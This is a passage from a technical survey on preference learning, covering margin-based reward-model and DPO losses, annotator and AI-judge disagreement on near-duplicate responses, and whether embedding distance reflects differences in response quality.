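With γ = 0.5, a pair with similarity 0.95 and a score gap of 0.2 has a cost of 0.70, while a pair with similarity 0.3 and a gap of 3 has a cost of 0.17. The margin is an average of such costs across a training batch. To compute it, the method matches all the preferred responses in the batch with all the rejected ones, including those for other prompts, in the way that minimizes the total cost. It therefore gives little weight to high-cost matches, such as that between a response and its own near-copy, which works against the stated aim. Li and colleagues report better results than several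 other reward-model methods, but the similarity of each pair may contribute less to the gains than their description suggests.

Each rule suits one kind of near-duplicate. A small margin is right for the two sentences about Paris, and a large one for the two solutions with opposite signs. Unlike a similarity score, an annotator's grade can distinguish these cases.

### Margins in DPO

In DPO, the margin goes into the same place, with the implied gap g instead of the score gap:

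L = −log σ(g − m)

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed this in 2024 as ODPO, or DPO with an offset. The change in log-probability that a margin requires depends on β. For a margin of 3, the log-probability of the preferred response has to increase by 30 relative to that of the rejected one when β = 0.1, and by 3,000 when β = 0.001.

That may help to explain a disappointing result in HelpSteer2-Preference. The ordinary, margin and scaled versions of DPO scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0 on AlpacaEval 2.0, with standard errors of about 1.7, and were equally close on two other benchmarks. The margin version used β = 0.001, so if its margins were still 1, 2 and 3, the implied gaps would have stayed near zero by comparison. A "slightly better" label would then have pushed with a force of about 0.73 throughout training, and a "much better" label with about 0.95, so the grades would have made little difference.

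Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, add a scale q that varies with the prompt, because some prompts are vague and produce less certain judgments. Their method, UNM-DPO, puts one of two expressions inside the logistic function:

advantage-only: g/q − τm

whole-residual: (g − τm)/q

where τ converts grades into units of reward. Suppose τm = 1 and q = 2. In the advantage-only version, the implied gap must exceed 2 to clear the margin. In the whole-residual version it must exceed only 1, but the loss reacts half as sharply to gaps on either side. The first version treats a grade as a multiple of the noise for that prompt, and the second treats it as a fixed amount of reward.

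To learn q, Khorasani and colleagues split the prompts into five parts and train five preliminary models, each on four of the parts. They use each model to compute the implied gaps for the part it wasn't trained on. A small network then learns a scale between 0.5 and 2 from features of the prompt. Prompts where the gaps fall short of their margins tend to get a larger scale. The shortfall could come from noisy annotators, a difficult task or a poor preliminary model. Khorasani and colleagues don't claim to separate these causes.

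The model was an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data. The table gives win rates against ordinary DPO on two sets of prompts. Length normalisation means dividing each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens.

| Version | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Margin only | 58.13% | 54.75% |
| Margin and scale (whole-residual) | 59.38% | 55.81% |
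| Margin and length normalisation | 62.00% | 56.56% |
| Margin, scale and length normalisation | 68.00% | 65.31% |

The results of 68.00% and 65.31% therefore depend on all three changes. The scale adds about one point without length normalisation and six to nine points with it. It isn't clear that margins for strength contribute the most, since SimPO, a length-normalised method that ignores grades, won 61.00% and 58.94%. A reward model, rather than people, judged the outputs, and each version was trained only once.

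The scale q divides the utility gap, as the distance does in the moderate utility model, but q depends only on the prompt because the network that sets it receives no information about the responses. If one prompt has a near-duplicate pair and a pair of very different responses, both get the same q. In the HelpSteer3 training data, 97% of the prompts have only one pair, so nearly every pair has its own scale, but replacing a distant pair with a near-duplicate one would still leave q unchanged.

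Khorasani and colleagues also checked whether the stated strength of a preference predicts how another annotator votes. They held out one annotator's judgment of a pair and looked at cases where the others all agreed on the better response. The held-out annotator agreed with them 96.35% of the time when the others' average grade was 1.5 or lower, and 100% of the time, across nearly 4,000 votes, when it was higher.

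Such perfect agreement is suspicious because filtering could have produced it. In HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and discarded the pair if they spanned more than two points. If it filtered HelpSteer3 the same way, it would have discarded any pair with one vote of −1 and two votes of 2, and only pairs with the weakest grades could have kept a dissenting vote. The check is therefore poor evidence that strong grades go with high vote shares, though that is plausible.

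### Letting sensitivity vary

*MixDPO* needs no grades. It replaces DPO's fixed β with a range of values. If D is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, the loss is

L = −log E( σ(βD) )

where E is now the average over a distribution of β, which training learns along with the language model. Suppose β is 0.02 or 0.18 with equal probability, for an average of 0.1. At D = −20, where the model has the pair badly wrong, ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 has a loss of 2.13 and the mixture has 1.54. The push to correct the pair is only a quarter as strong, because the mixture allows for the possibility that the preference was a weak one.

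The distribution is the same for every pair, so MixDPO can represent how much preference strength varies in a dataset without identifying which preferences are strong. A pair gets gentler treatment when the language model fails to fit it. Such a pair could equally be a mislabelled near-duplicate or an important correction that the model has yet to learn. The paper reports a gain of 11.2 points over DPO for a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Khorasani and colleagues didn't fully retune the rival methods in their experiments, where a version of MixDPO had win rates of 50.00% and 48.06% against DPO, so it made no clear difference.

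### Ranking strength within groups

ResponseRank compares response times only within groups, such as the judgments of one annotator. Kaufmann and colleagues rank each group's judgments from quickest to slowest, without converting the times into numerical measures of preference strength.

The reward model then has to reproduce the ranking. Each judgment in a group has a score gap, s₁, s₂ and so on, from the strongest apparent preference to the weakest. An artificial entry with a gap of zero always comes last. The probability of the whole ranking is a product of choices, in which each entry in turn has to beat all those below it. For two judgments,

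P = exp(s₁) / ( exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1 ) × exp(s₂) / ( exp(s₂) + 1 )

The 1 is the artificial entry, since exp(0) = 1. It trains the model to give the preferred response the higher score, because a negative gap would rank below the entry's zero. If s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the loss is 0.72. If the gaps are swapped, so that s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2, the loss rises to 1.53, even though the model still picks the right response in both pairs. Bradley–Terry would give both cases the same loss. With only one judgment in a group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, so a developer can put any judgment that lacks good evidence of strength in its own group.

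Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson distance correlation to test whether a model has learned preference strength. It correlates the true and predicted absolute utility gaps across random pairs of items. "Distance" refers to these gaps, not to how different two texts are. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the model has learned nothing about strength. Because the measure ignores signs, a model that reversed every preference could still score 1, so it needs to be paired with accuracy. It also requires known utilities, which in practice limits it to simulations. In simulations, ResponseRank scored higher than Bradley–Terry, and shuffling the response times removed much of the advantage.

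Kaufmann and colleagues then trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of chatbot responses. They compared three signs of strength and tested the results on RewardBench 2:

- **Agreement among the four annotators** improved accuracy by 3.0 points over Bradley–Terry. It also matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs, though each pair needs several judgments.
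- **Stated strength**, recorded only as "slight" or "clear", improved accuracy by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.
- **Response time** did poorly. Annotators also had to write justifications and fill in other ratings, which probably obscured the time they spent choosing.

The weak result for stated strength is a reason for caution about asking annotators how much better one output is. But it comes from a two-step scale, and the rankings could only use pairs that the same annotator had graded differently, so it doesn't show that the finer NVIDIA grades are uninformative.

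### Could distance rank preferences?

ResponseRank needs only a signal that rises with preference strength within each group. Kaufmann and colleagues didn't try the distance between responses as this signal, but it would fit into the method easily. A developer would group similar judgments, rank the pairs in each group from most to least dissimilar, and take the direction of each preference from the annotator.

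This works only if pairs that are further apart have larger utility gaps, at least within a group. He and Natenzon split the difference between two options into a part that affects value and a part that doesn't. If the second part is about the same for every pair in a group, the pairs that are further apart must differ more in value. That condition might hold for translations of one sentence that contain different numbers of errors. It would fail for poems, where most of the difference may not affect quality.

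Grouping by annotator accounts for differences in speed, but it wouldn't help here. The groups would have to separate types of task and perhaps response lengths, and even then a few pairs could harm training. Suppose a group contains the pair of solutions with opposite signs, whose correct score gap is 3, and a pair of poems whose gap is 0.5. Ranking the pairs by distance puts the poems first and gives a loss of 2.67, compared with 0.60 for the correct order. Training would then shrink the gap between the right and wrong solutions. A developer could avoid this by putting each mathematics or code pair in its own group.

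A fair test would compare rankings by distance with random rankings on data from a different source. In the MultiPref experiment, even random rankings beat the main Bradley–Terry baseline on held-out pairs from the same dataset, apparently because they prevented overfitting. They didn't beat it on RewardBench 2.

Distance may be more useful for forming the groups than for ranking pairs within them. Agreement was the best signal in the experiment, but if similarity makes comparisons easier, a close pair will produce more agreement than a distant pair with the same utility gap. Ranking all pairs by agreement would then overstate preferences between similar responses. Comparing agreement only among pairs that are about equally far apart would reduce this error without assuming that distant responses differ more in value.

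## How annotators judge near-duplicate pairs

If agreement among annotators is a sign of preference strength, developers need to know how it changes when two responses are nearly the same. Choice models suggest that similarity makes a given difference in value easier to see, while common sense suggests that annotators have to guess between near-duplicates. Testing either idea requires separating closeness in quality (a small utility gap) from closeness in content (a small distance between the responses). Most studies of annotators vary closeness in quality, or let both vary together.

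### Where annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. In MultiPref, annotators compared the responses directly and could declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, and the paper treated the difference between an annotator's two ratings as that person's preference.

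Agreement was low, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The quadratic version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-step difference between grades counts four times as much as a one-step difference.

Annotators favoured opposite responses in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures exclude pairs where nobody expressed more than a slight preference. Many near-duplicates were probably excluded, so the rate of disagreement about them could be quite different.

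Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disagreements and sorted the causes into ten categories. The table lists those that accounted for at least 10% of cases in either dataset. A disagreement can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
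| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

In one pair, the responses discussed whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one in 356 words and the other in 53. The difference in length is obvious, and people disagree about which length is better. Near-duplicates usually have the same length and format and interpret the prompt in the same way, so disagreement about them must come from other causes, and missed errors probably account for a larger share of it. Zhang and colleagues note that errors can be difficult to detect.

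Much of this disagreement doesn't show up in reward models' predictions. A Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes in MultiPref gave its favoured response an average win probability of 79% when annotators agreed, and still 66% when most of them had called the pair a tie.

Later studies also found modest agreement. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators rejudged pairs from an existing dataset and matched the original labels 59% of the time. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three responses separately. At least two responses won majority acceptance on 79% of 107 prompts. The researchers interpret this as a sign that several answers are valid from different cultural viewpoints. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if three people accepted responses at random at that rate, at least two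 responses would win a majority on about 80% of prompts. The result shows that a forced choice can hide broad acceptance, but it isn't evidence of distinct viewpoints.

### Asking the same person twice

Disagreement between people doesn't show whether each person has a settled view. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of this. Participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, where only one response in each pair drew on the participant's personal memories. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

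| First judgment | Preferred the same response again |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The scale included "about the same", and a move to that answer counted as a change, so outright reversals may have been rarer than the changes shown in the table. Suppose every change was a reversal and a person picks the better response with probability p each time. Two picks then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The 58.6% agreement rate would imply a p of 0.71, and the 73.9% rate a p of 0.85, which correspond to Bradley–Terry score gaps of 0.88 and 1.70. By this estimate, a "slightly better" label should get less weight than a "much better" one, but it is still informative.

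The sample is too small to establish the difference. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 15-point gap would have a standard error of about 11 points. The pairs were also far from near-duplicates, because a language model had screened 100 candidates per participant and kept the 15 with the most substantial differences due to the memories. The test is therefore relevant to stated strength, but it doesn't show how stable judgments of very similar texts are.

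### When responses are close in quality

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked experts to rank research reports from six AI systems, three reports at a time. Two experts ranked each set, and ties were allowed. The researchers then calculated agreement for subsets of the systems:

| Systems compared | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% |
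| The three best | 57.0% |
| All six | 55.0% |
| A high, a middle and a low performer | 64.1% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% |

Agreement was higher when the systems differed more in quality, but this evidence is suggestive at most. The study had 600 pairwise comparisons and 15 possible pairings of systems. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each pairing had about 40, and the 18-point difference between the top and bottom rows has a standard error of about 11 points. The two best systems are also closely related, while the most distinct ones have different goals and designs, so the reports may have differed in content as well as quality.

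Much of the disagreement concerned ties. In the 55.0% figure, a comparison counts as a disagreement if one expert declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that half-credit for such cases would raise agreement to 82.9%. But half-credit could raise it to at most 77.5%, since it can add only half of the missing 45 points, so the 82.9% probably reflects full credit. If so, the experts picked opposite winners in only about 17% of comparisons.

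An experiment in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to varying similarity. For each question in the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote one answer each. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers to each question. Graduate students compared the answers to 50 sampled questions in both orders, with a different student judging each order.

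The two verdicts on a pair conflicted 14.5% of the time in the easy set and 33.2% in the hard set, counting a tie in one order and a winner in the other as a conflict. Because different people saw the two orders, these rates combine disagreement between people with any effect of order. The average comparison took 7.3 minutes in the easy set and 10.4 minutes in the hard set.

Answers from a single model are probably closer in both quality and content. A reward model's scores confirmed that the hard set varied less in quality, but Feng and colleagues didn't measure how similar the texts were. If similarity made the comparisons easier, the effect was too small to offset the smaller gaps in quality. In He and Natenzon's terms, the part of the difference that affects value probably shrank more than the part that doesn't.

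### When responses are close in wording

None of these studies sorts human judgments by embedding distance or edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other. Studies that do this for chatbot responses are hard to find, so there is little direct evidence on whether people agree more or less about near-duplicates than about less similar pairs with the same utility gap.

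*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) provides some evidence on whether people recognise near-duplicates. Its annotators rated how similar two responses were, instead of choosing the better one. When the responses were identical, annotators gave the maximum rating 46 times out of 48. On ordinary pairs, agreement (measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.606 for similarity of form but only 0.329 for similarity of meaning. Still, two ratings of meaning were within one point of each other on the five-point scale 81.5% of the time.

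People can therefore spot exact copies and agree fairly well about whether two texts look alike, but they agree much less about whether the texts mean the same thing. A developer who defines near-duplicates by meaning can't expect annotators to agree on which pairs qualify.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) develops a theory for preference datasets that contain near-copies. It defines approximate clones as options that are very close under some distance measure and that every annotator values almost equally. The two sentences about Paris meet both conditions, while the two solutions with opposite signs meet only the first. How often annotators value similar texts almost equally is an empirical question.

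A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether annotators miss more errors when the surrounding text is the same, or find them more easily because nothing else has changed. Researchers could edit a response to create harmless rewordings and factual errors at several edit distances, then have people compare each version with the original twice, with a tie option.

### AI judges and the order of responses

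AI judges are easier to test than human annotators, because a researcher can show a judge the same pair in both orders or ask it to compare a text with itself. In Feng and colleagues' study, the most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave conflicting verdicts on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones when the order of the responses was swapped. For GPT-5-Chat, the rates were 14.3% and 43.6%. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, likewise reports that judges' preference for a position is strongest when the responses are close in quality.

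Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, separate this position bias from preference for a response. Their judges answered on a scale from +2, for "A much better", to −2, for "B much better". Let q be the judge's preference for a particular response and b its bias towards slot A. If the response starts in slot A and then moves to slot B, the two verdicts are

v₁ = q + b

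v₂ = −q + b

so q = (v₁ − v₂)/2 and b = (v₁ + v₂)/2. A judge that gives +1 before the swap and 0 after it has a preference of 0.5 and a bias of 0.5. The table gives the average bias over 500 swapped pairs, along with the results of 4,000 comparisons in which both slots held the same text:

| Judge | Bias towards slot A | Declared a tie on identical texts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.33 | 95.8% |
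| Qwen3.5 9B | −0.33 | 99.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | +0.89 | 42.3% |

DeepSeek and Qwen almost always rated identical texts as ties, but both tended to favour the text in slot B when the texts differed. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its judges always rated identical plain texts as ties, but order affected their verdicts when only one text had citation-like formatting. A judge that passes a test with identical texts may therefore still have a position bias on near-duplicates.

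The direction of position bias can also vary within a single model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model had 329 order-dependent results. It chose the second position in both orders in 273 of them and the first position in both orders in 27. The two studies used different tasks, so a correction measured on one task may be wrong for another.

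An ordinary noisy judge also changes its verdict sometimes. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) offers a way to tell noise from position bias. If a judge sees a pair in both orders and picks its preferred response with probability p each time, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If it ignores the content and picks the first response with probability f, they conflict with probability f² + (1 − f)², which is at least 50% and reaches 79% when f is 0.88. A conflict rate above 50% therefore requires some position bias, while a lower rate could come from noise, a milder bias or both.

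If two texts are identical and the judge can't declare a tie, only their position can decide the answer. If a judge always picks the first text, averaging its verdicts over both orders, as in Mazeika and colleagues' study, gives 50%. That is correct for identical texts but wrong for near-duplicates when one contains a serious error.

Length can also decide a close comparison. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, looks at pairs that humans rated as ties but the judge didn't. The judge picked the longer response in 68.7% of them, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Swapping the order of the responses wouldn't remove this bias. Under Bradley–Terry, a 68.7% vote share implies a score gap of 0.79 between responses that people considered equal. A reward model trained on such labels could learn to reward extra words.

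### When there is no settled preference

Some labels may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check for this before they decide how to combine annotators' answers. They distinguish four kinds of response:

- **Non-attitudes** come from people who have no preference and answer because the task requires it. These should receive little or no weight.
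- **Constructed preferences** form during the task, from whatever considerations stand out at the time. They are weak evidence and need cautious interpretation.
- **Measurement artifacts** come from problems such as careless reading or a confusing task. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.
- **Genuine preferences** stay fairly stable over time and across equivalent wordings. These are suitable for training.

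Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, where a person's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points. In one case, a person saw an exchange in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. The person saw it three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

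Those proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers classified only inconsistent cases. The ratings also concern single responses, so a person may simply have used the scale differently each time. A direct comparison would avoid that problem, but two nearly identical greetings would give people even less basis for a preference.

Choice models allow for inconsistency by treating someone who picks A 75% of the time as having a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept training on such choices when they reflect constructed preferences, but not when they reflect non-attitudes or depend on irrelevant features such as presentation order. Random non-attitudes would average out to a score gap of zero only with many judgments of the same pair, which most datasets lack.

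Consistent choices don't prove a prior preference either. Like Slovic's students, annotators could settle on an easy rule for near-duplicates, such as picking the shorter output, and apply it every time.

### What an even split implies for the label

A 50–50 vote can have several causes, which call for different treatments. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* shows that collecting repeated judgments from the same person and adding a no-preference option help to distinguish these causes. The table applies this to cases with only one cause. Its two middle columns give the chance that a second judgment of the pair differs from the first.

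| Cause of the split | Second judgment by another person | Second judgment by the same person | "No preference", if allowed | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary noise | 50% | 50% | 0% | Average more judgments |
| Settled but opposite values | 50% | 0% | 0% | Keep both views or model the groups separately |
| An unclear prompt that people read differently | 50% | 0% | 0% | Clarify the prompt and ask again |
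| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% | Record a tie or give the label little weight |
| An important difference that nobody notices | 50% | 50% | 100% | Point it out and ask again |

Lowering the weight is appropriate in only some of these cases. If people have opposite values, each label may reliably reflect one person's strong preference, and a low weight would discard that information. If the prompt is unclear, the labels may be reliable but based on two different readings of it.

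The last two rows differ only in the treatment, so someone has to check the difference between the two outputs to tell whether the near-duplicates are equally good or contain an error that everyone overlooks.

### An error that nobody noticed

Suppose a user asks how to roast a chicken. Two 200-word responses are identical except that one gives the recommended internal temperature as 165°F, the official US figure, and the other gives it as 156°F. Annotators must pick one. None of the 100 annotators notices the swapped digits, and their votes split 50–50.

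The developer then highlights the two numbers, explains which is correct and asks again. This time 98 annotators choose the response with 165°F. The estimated Bradley–Terry gap rises from zero to log(98/2), or 3.89, although the texts and the harm that the wrong temperature could do have not changed.

More generally, suppose a share n of annotators notices the error and picks the correct response, while the rest guess. The correct response then receives a vote share of n + (1 − n)/2:

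| Annotators who notice the error | Vote share for the correct response | Gap inferred by Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 96% | 98% | 3.89 |

In this example, the inferred gap measures how many people noticed the error, not how much the error matters. A single label from the last row is far more reliable than one from the first, although the distance between the responses is the same in both rows.

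Suppose the developer gives all near-duplicate pairs a tenth of the usual weight. This rule mostly suppresses random guesses before the correction, but afterward it suppresses some of the most reliable labels in the dataset. If the reward model starts with equal scores for the two responses, the corrected labels push them apart with an average force of 0.48 at full weight, but only 0.05 under the rule.

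## Whether embedding distance measures the difference that matters

A rule that gives near-duplicates a tenth of the usual weight makes sense only if a small distance between outputs means that their differences matter little. In the roast chicken example, swapping two digits made a dangerous difference, but the distance between the two texts would be tiny by almost any measure. How rare such cases are depends on both the distance measure and the data.

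### What a distance would have to guarantee

Write u for utility and d for distance. A small distance would be reliable evidence of a small utility gap if, for every pair of responses to a prompt,

|u(a) − u(b)| ≤ L × d(a, b)

where L is a fixed number. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. If L = 4, two responses at a distance of 0.1 can differ in utility by at most 0.4, so under Bradley–Terry no more than 60% of judges would favour the better one. At a distance of 1, the limit is 4, or 98% of judges, and the true gap could be anything from zero up to that. The condition therefore caps the gap for close pairs and implies almost nothing about distant ones. It could justify weakening the labels on close pairs, but not strengthening the labels on distant pairs.

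Some value of L works for any finite dataset without exact duplicates, but the worst pair may make it too large to be useful. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited software that uses embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. In one pair, the original instruction was to withhold a study drug from anyone who reports chest tightness, and the altered version was to administer it. The two have a cosine similarity of 0.9608, which is a Euclidean distance of 0.28. If 98% of judges would prefer the safe instruction, the utility gap is 3.9 and L must be at least 14. This L loosens the cap for every other pair too. At a distance of 0.1, the cap rises from 0.4 to 1.4, which allows an 80% vote, and at a distance of 0.6 it allows more than 99.9%.

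A developer could settle for a weaker assumption, that closer pairs have smaller gaps on average. That tolerates exceptions, but it then matters how common they are. (In a reward model's own final layer, the cap holds automatically for predicted scores, which is a fact about the network and not about the responses.)

### Negations, digits and signs

It is easy to produce sentence pairs whose embedding distance doesn't reflect how much their meanings differ. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) uses a long sentence announcing that extra funding may be available for Fulbright scholars. Changing "may" to "may very well" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gives 0.98. The paper attributes the problem to small but important changes inside larger blocks of text.

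Embedding models also often misjudge numerical differences. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 models on phrases such as "5 meters", whose true distances are known. Given one measurement and two others to compare with it, the models rated the numerically nearer one as more similar 68% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. The best model managed 75%, and larger models were not clearly better. The two models examined most closely rated 2.5 meters as more similar to 7.5 meters than to 3 meters, apparently because the strings "2.5" and "7.5" look alike.

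The embeddings might contain the information but weight it badly. Opitz and Michail tested this by training a linear model to reweight the dimensions, but the average rank correlation with true distance rose only from 0.33 to 0.36. The two embedding models did a little better on signs, roughly separating negative from positive measurements. But these measurements were two-word phrases, which are an easier case than a page of algebra with one missing minus sign.

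In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested embedding models on whole sentences. For each of 1,000 financial questions, they wrote two answers that differ only in a number. For example, the answers to "Who owns over 15% of the company?" might give a 20% stake and a 5% stake. A model passed if it placed the correct answer closer to the question. Across 13 models, accuracy averaged 54% (chance is 50%). The best result was 74%, on numbers such as 0.8, while accuracy on four-digit integers was at chance. This test is stricter than necessary for a distance measure, because a model could place the two answers far apart without placing the correct one closer to the question.

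Frias shows that embeddings can represent a reversal of meaning to some extent, despite these results. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, and restate it by changing nearly all the words. In Frias's examples, a typical reversal had a word overlap of 0.72 with the original (shared words as a fraction of all distinct words in the two texts), while a faithful restatement had 0.06. Reversals changed the embedding less than restatements did in all 180 comparisons, but when Frias matched the pairs for word overlap, reversals changed it more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

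With overlap matched, the two strongest encoders gave a paraphrase a higher similarity than a reversal 79–90% of the time. The collections are small, with ten pairs of each type per task, but the result is relevant to near-duplicates, which have high overlap whether or not the change matters. A good encoder might therefore partly separate harmless near-duplicates from harmful ones. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares harmless insertions with negations and finds that some models can distinguish the two and others can't. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports large gains on negation tests after fine-tuning on synthetic examples.

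A fixed cutoff wastes much of this ability. In Frias's data, the best cosine similarity cutoff for pairs with high overlap differed from the best cutoff for pairs with low overlap by 0.11 to 0.56. One deployed check raised an alarm only below a similarity of 0.60. It missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test because they all scored above 0.83.

### Splitting similarity into preference and wording

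Blair and colleagues offer an explanation of what goes wrong, in a setting where people's preferences are known. On online deliberation platforms, participants write their own opinion on an issue and then vote on or rate other statements. They use 11 datasets with 1,462 participants to test whether a statement's similarity to a person's own text predicts that person's approval.

Their model divides the embedding space into two parts at right angles to each other. One part, S, holds stance and values, and the other holds everything irrelevant to preference, such as style and wording. Because the parts are at right angles, the cosine similarity between a person's text a and a statement x is a simple sum:

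cos(a, x) = (similarity within S) + (similarity in the rest)

Ordinary cosine similarity gives preference and wording the same weight. In the example about religion and politics, the reversed statement ("illegal") had a similarity of 0.87 to the original, and the restatement had 0.82. Suppose the reversal's 0.87 consists of 0.03 for preference and 0.84 for wording, and the restatement's 0.82 consists of 0.16 and 0.66 (these splits are invented). The restatement scores 0.13 higher on preference but 0.18 lower on wording, so its total is lower. Halving the weight of wording gives 0.49 for the restatement and 0.45 for the reversal, which correctly ranks the restatement as more similar to the original.

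On ordinary data the two terms tend to agree, because people who share an opinion often share vocabulary. Blair and colleagues sorted statements into fifths by their similarity to the voter's own text. With each of four encoders, approval was about 15–20 percentage points higher in the most similar fifth than in the least similar. Either term could produce this association.

To separate opinion from wording, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite participants' opinions in two ways. A "preference match" keeps the opinion and changes the words, while a "semantic distractor" keeps most of the words and reverses the opinion. Each original and its two rewrites form one of 875 hard triplets, and an encoder passes if it places the match closer to the original than it places the distractor. The ordinary triplets in the table below pair a person's text with two statements that the person judged.

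| Encoder | Ordinary triplets | Hard triplets | Ordinary, after retraining | Hard, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% | 63.0% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% | 61.1% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 8.2% | 58.6% | 27.4% |

Blair and colleagues conclude that the apparent preference signal in ordinary data comes almost entirely from features like wording, but the hard triplets don't quite establish this. They combine reversals that share most of the original's words with restatements that share few, the same design that made every encoder seem to rank similarity backwards in Frias's audit. The 6% score shows that wording outweighs opinion when the two conflict as sharply as possible, but not how much each contributes when they agree.

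### Retraining and projection

For the retraining in the table, Blair and colleagues generated new hard triplets on unrelated political and social issues and adjusted each encoder to rank the match above the distractor, using a Bradley–Terry loss on the difference between the two similarities. They prove that the loss on such triplets falls when wording gets less weight than it does in cosine similarity. Sentence-T5-XL needed only 750 triplets and 46 training steps. The researchers stopped early because longer training would teach the encoder to treat shared wording as a sign of disagreement.

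In a control experiment, Sentence-T5-XL scored only 59.3% on hard triplets after training on triplets in which wording and opinion agreed, compared with 80.0% after training on triplets in which they conflicted. Training on conflicting triplets did not work for every model, though, as BGE-large and all-mpnet-base still chose the distractor about 70% of the time afterward.

The second method leaves the encoder unchanged. For each topic, Blair and colleagues use participants' votes to learn a linear projection that reduces the embedding to 20 numbers, and they predict utility from squared distance in the smaller space. With Sentence-T5-XL, this method reached 77.6% on ordinary triplets and 81.1% on hard ones, without any training on hard triplets. About 50 labelled comparisons per topic were enough for it to outperform the retrained encoder on ordinary triplets. So the original embedding already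 contained information about opinion, but ordinary cosine similarity obscured it.

In the legal/illegal example, the projection moves the reversal away from the original and the restatement closer to it. The reversal's similarity to the original falls from 0.87 to −0.74, while the restatement's rises from 0.82 to 0.99. The Euclidean distance between unit vectors goes from 0.51 to 1.87 for the reversal and from 0.60 to 0.14 for the restatement. A cap on the utility gap would be plausible with distances like these.

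Part of the 77.6% may simply reflect the projection learning which statements are popular with everyone, because three of the datasets have only five to ten statements each and the researchers split training from test data by participant. That can't explain the hard-triplet result, where the statements are new.

Wording also remains a problem after retraining. GPT-4o sorted 913 of the retrained encoder's errors by cause. It attributed 61% to surface similarity, 20.5% to participants writing too little to reveal a preference, which no encoder could fix, and 16.9% to subtle differences in values.

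### What carries over to two model responses

Blair and colleagues tested distances between a person's own text and statements by others. Each comparison in a preference dataset is between two responses, neither of which describes what the annotator wants, so the distance between them is a different quantity.

Their model implies that the distance between two statements limits how much more a person can value one than the other. Suppose a person values a statement less the further it lies from their own position. If one statement is 0.5 away and another is 0.9 away, the two must be at least 0.4 apart, by the triangle inequality. Two statements that nearly coincide must therefore be almost equally good. But two statements that each lie 0.7 away, on opposite sides of the person, are 1.4 apart and exactly equal in value. As before, distance sets a maximum difference in value but no minimum.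 That maximum depends on measuring distance in the part of the space that matters for preference.

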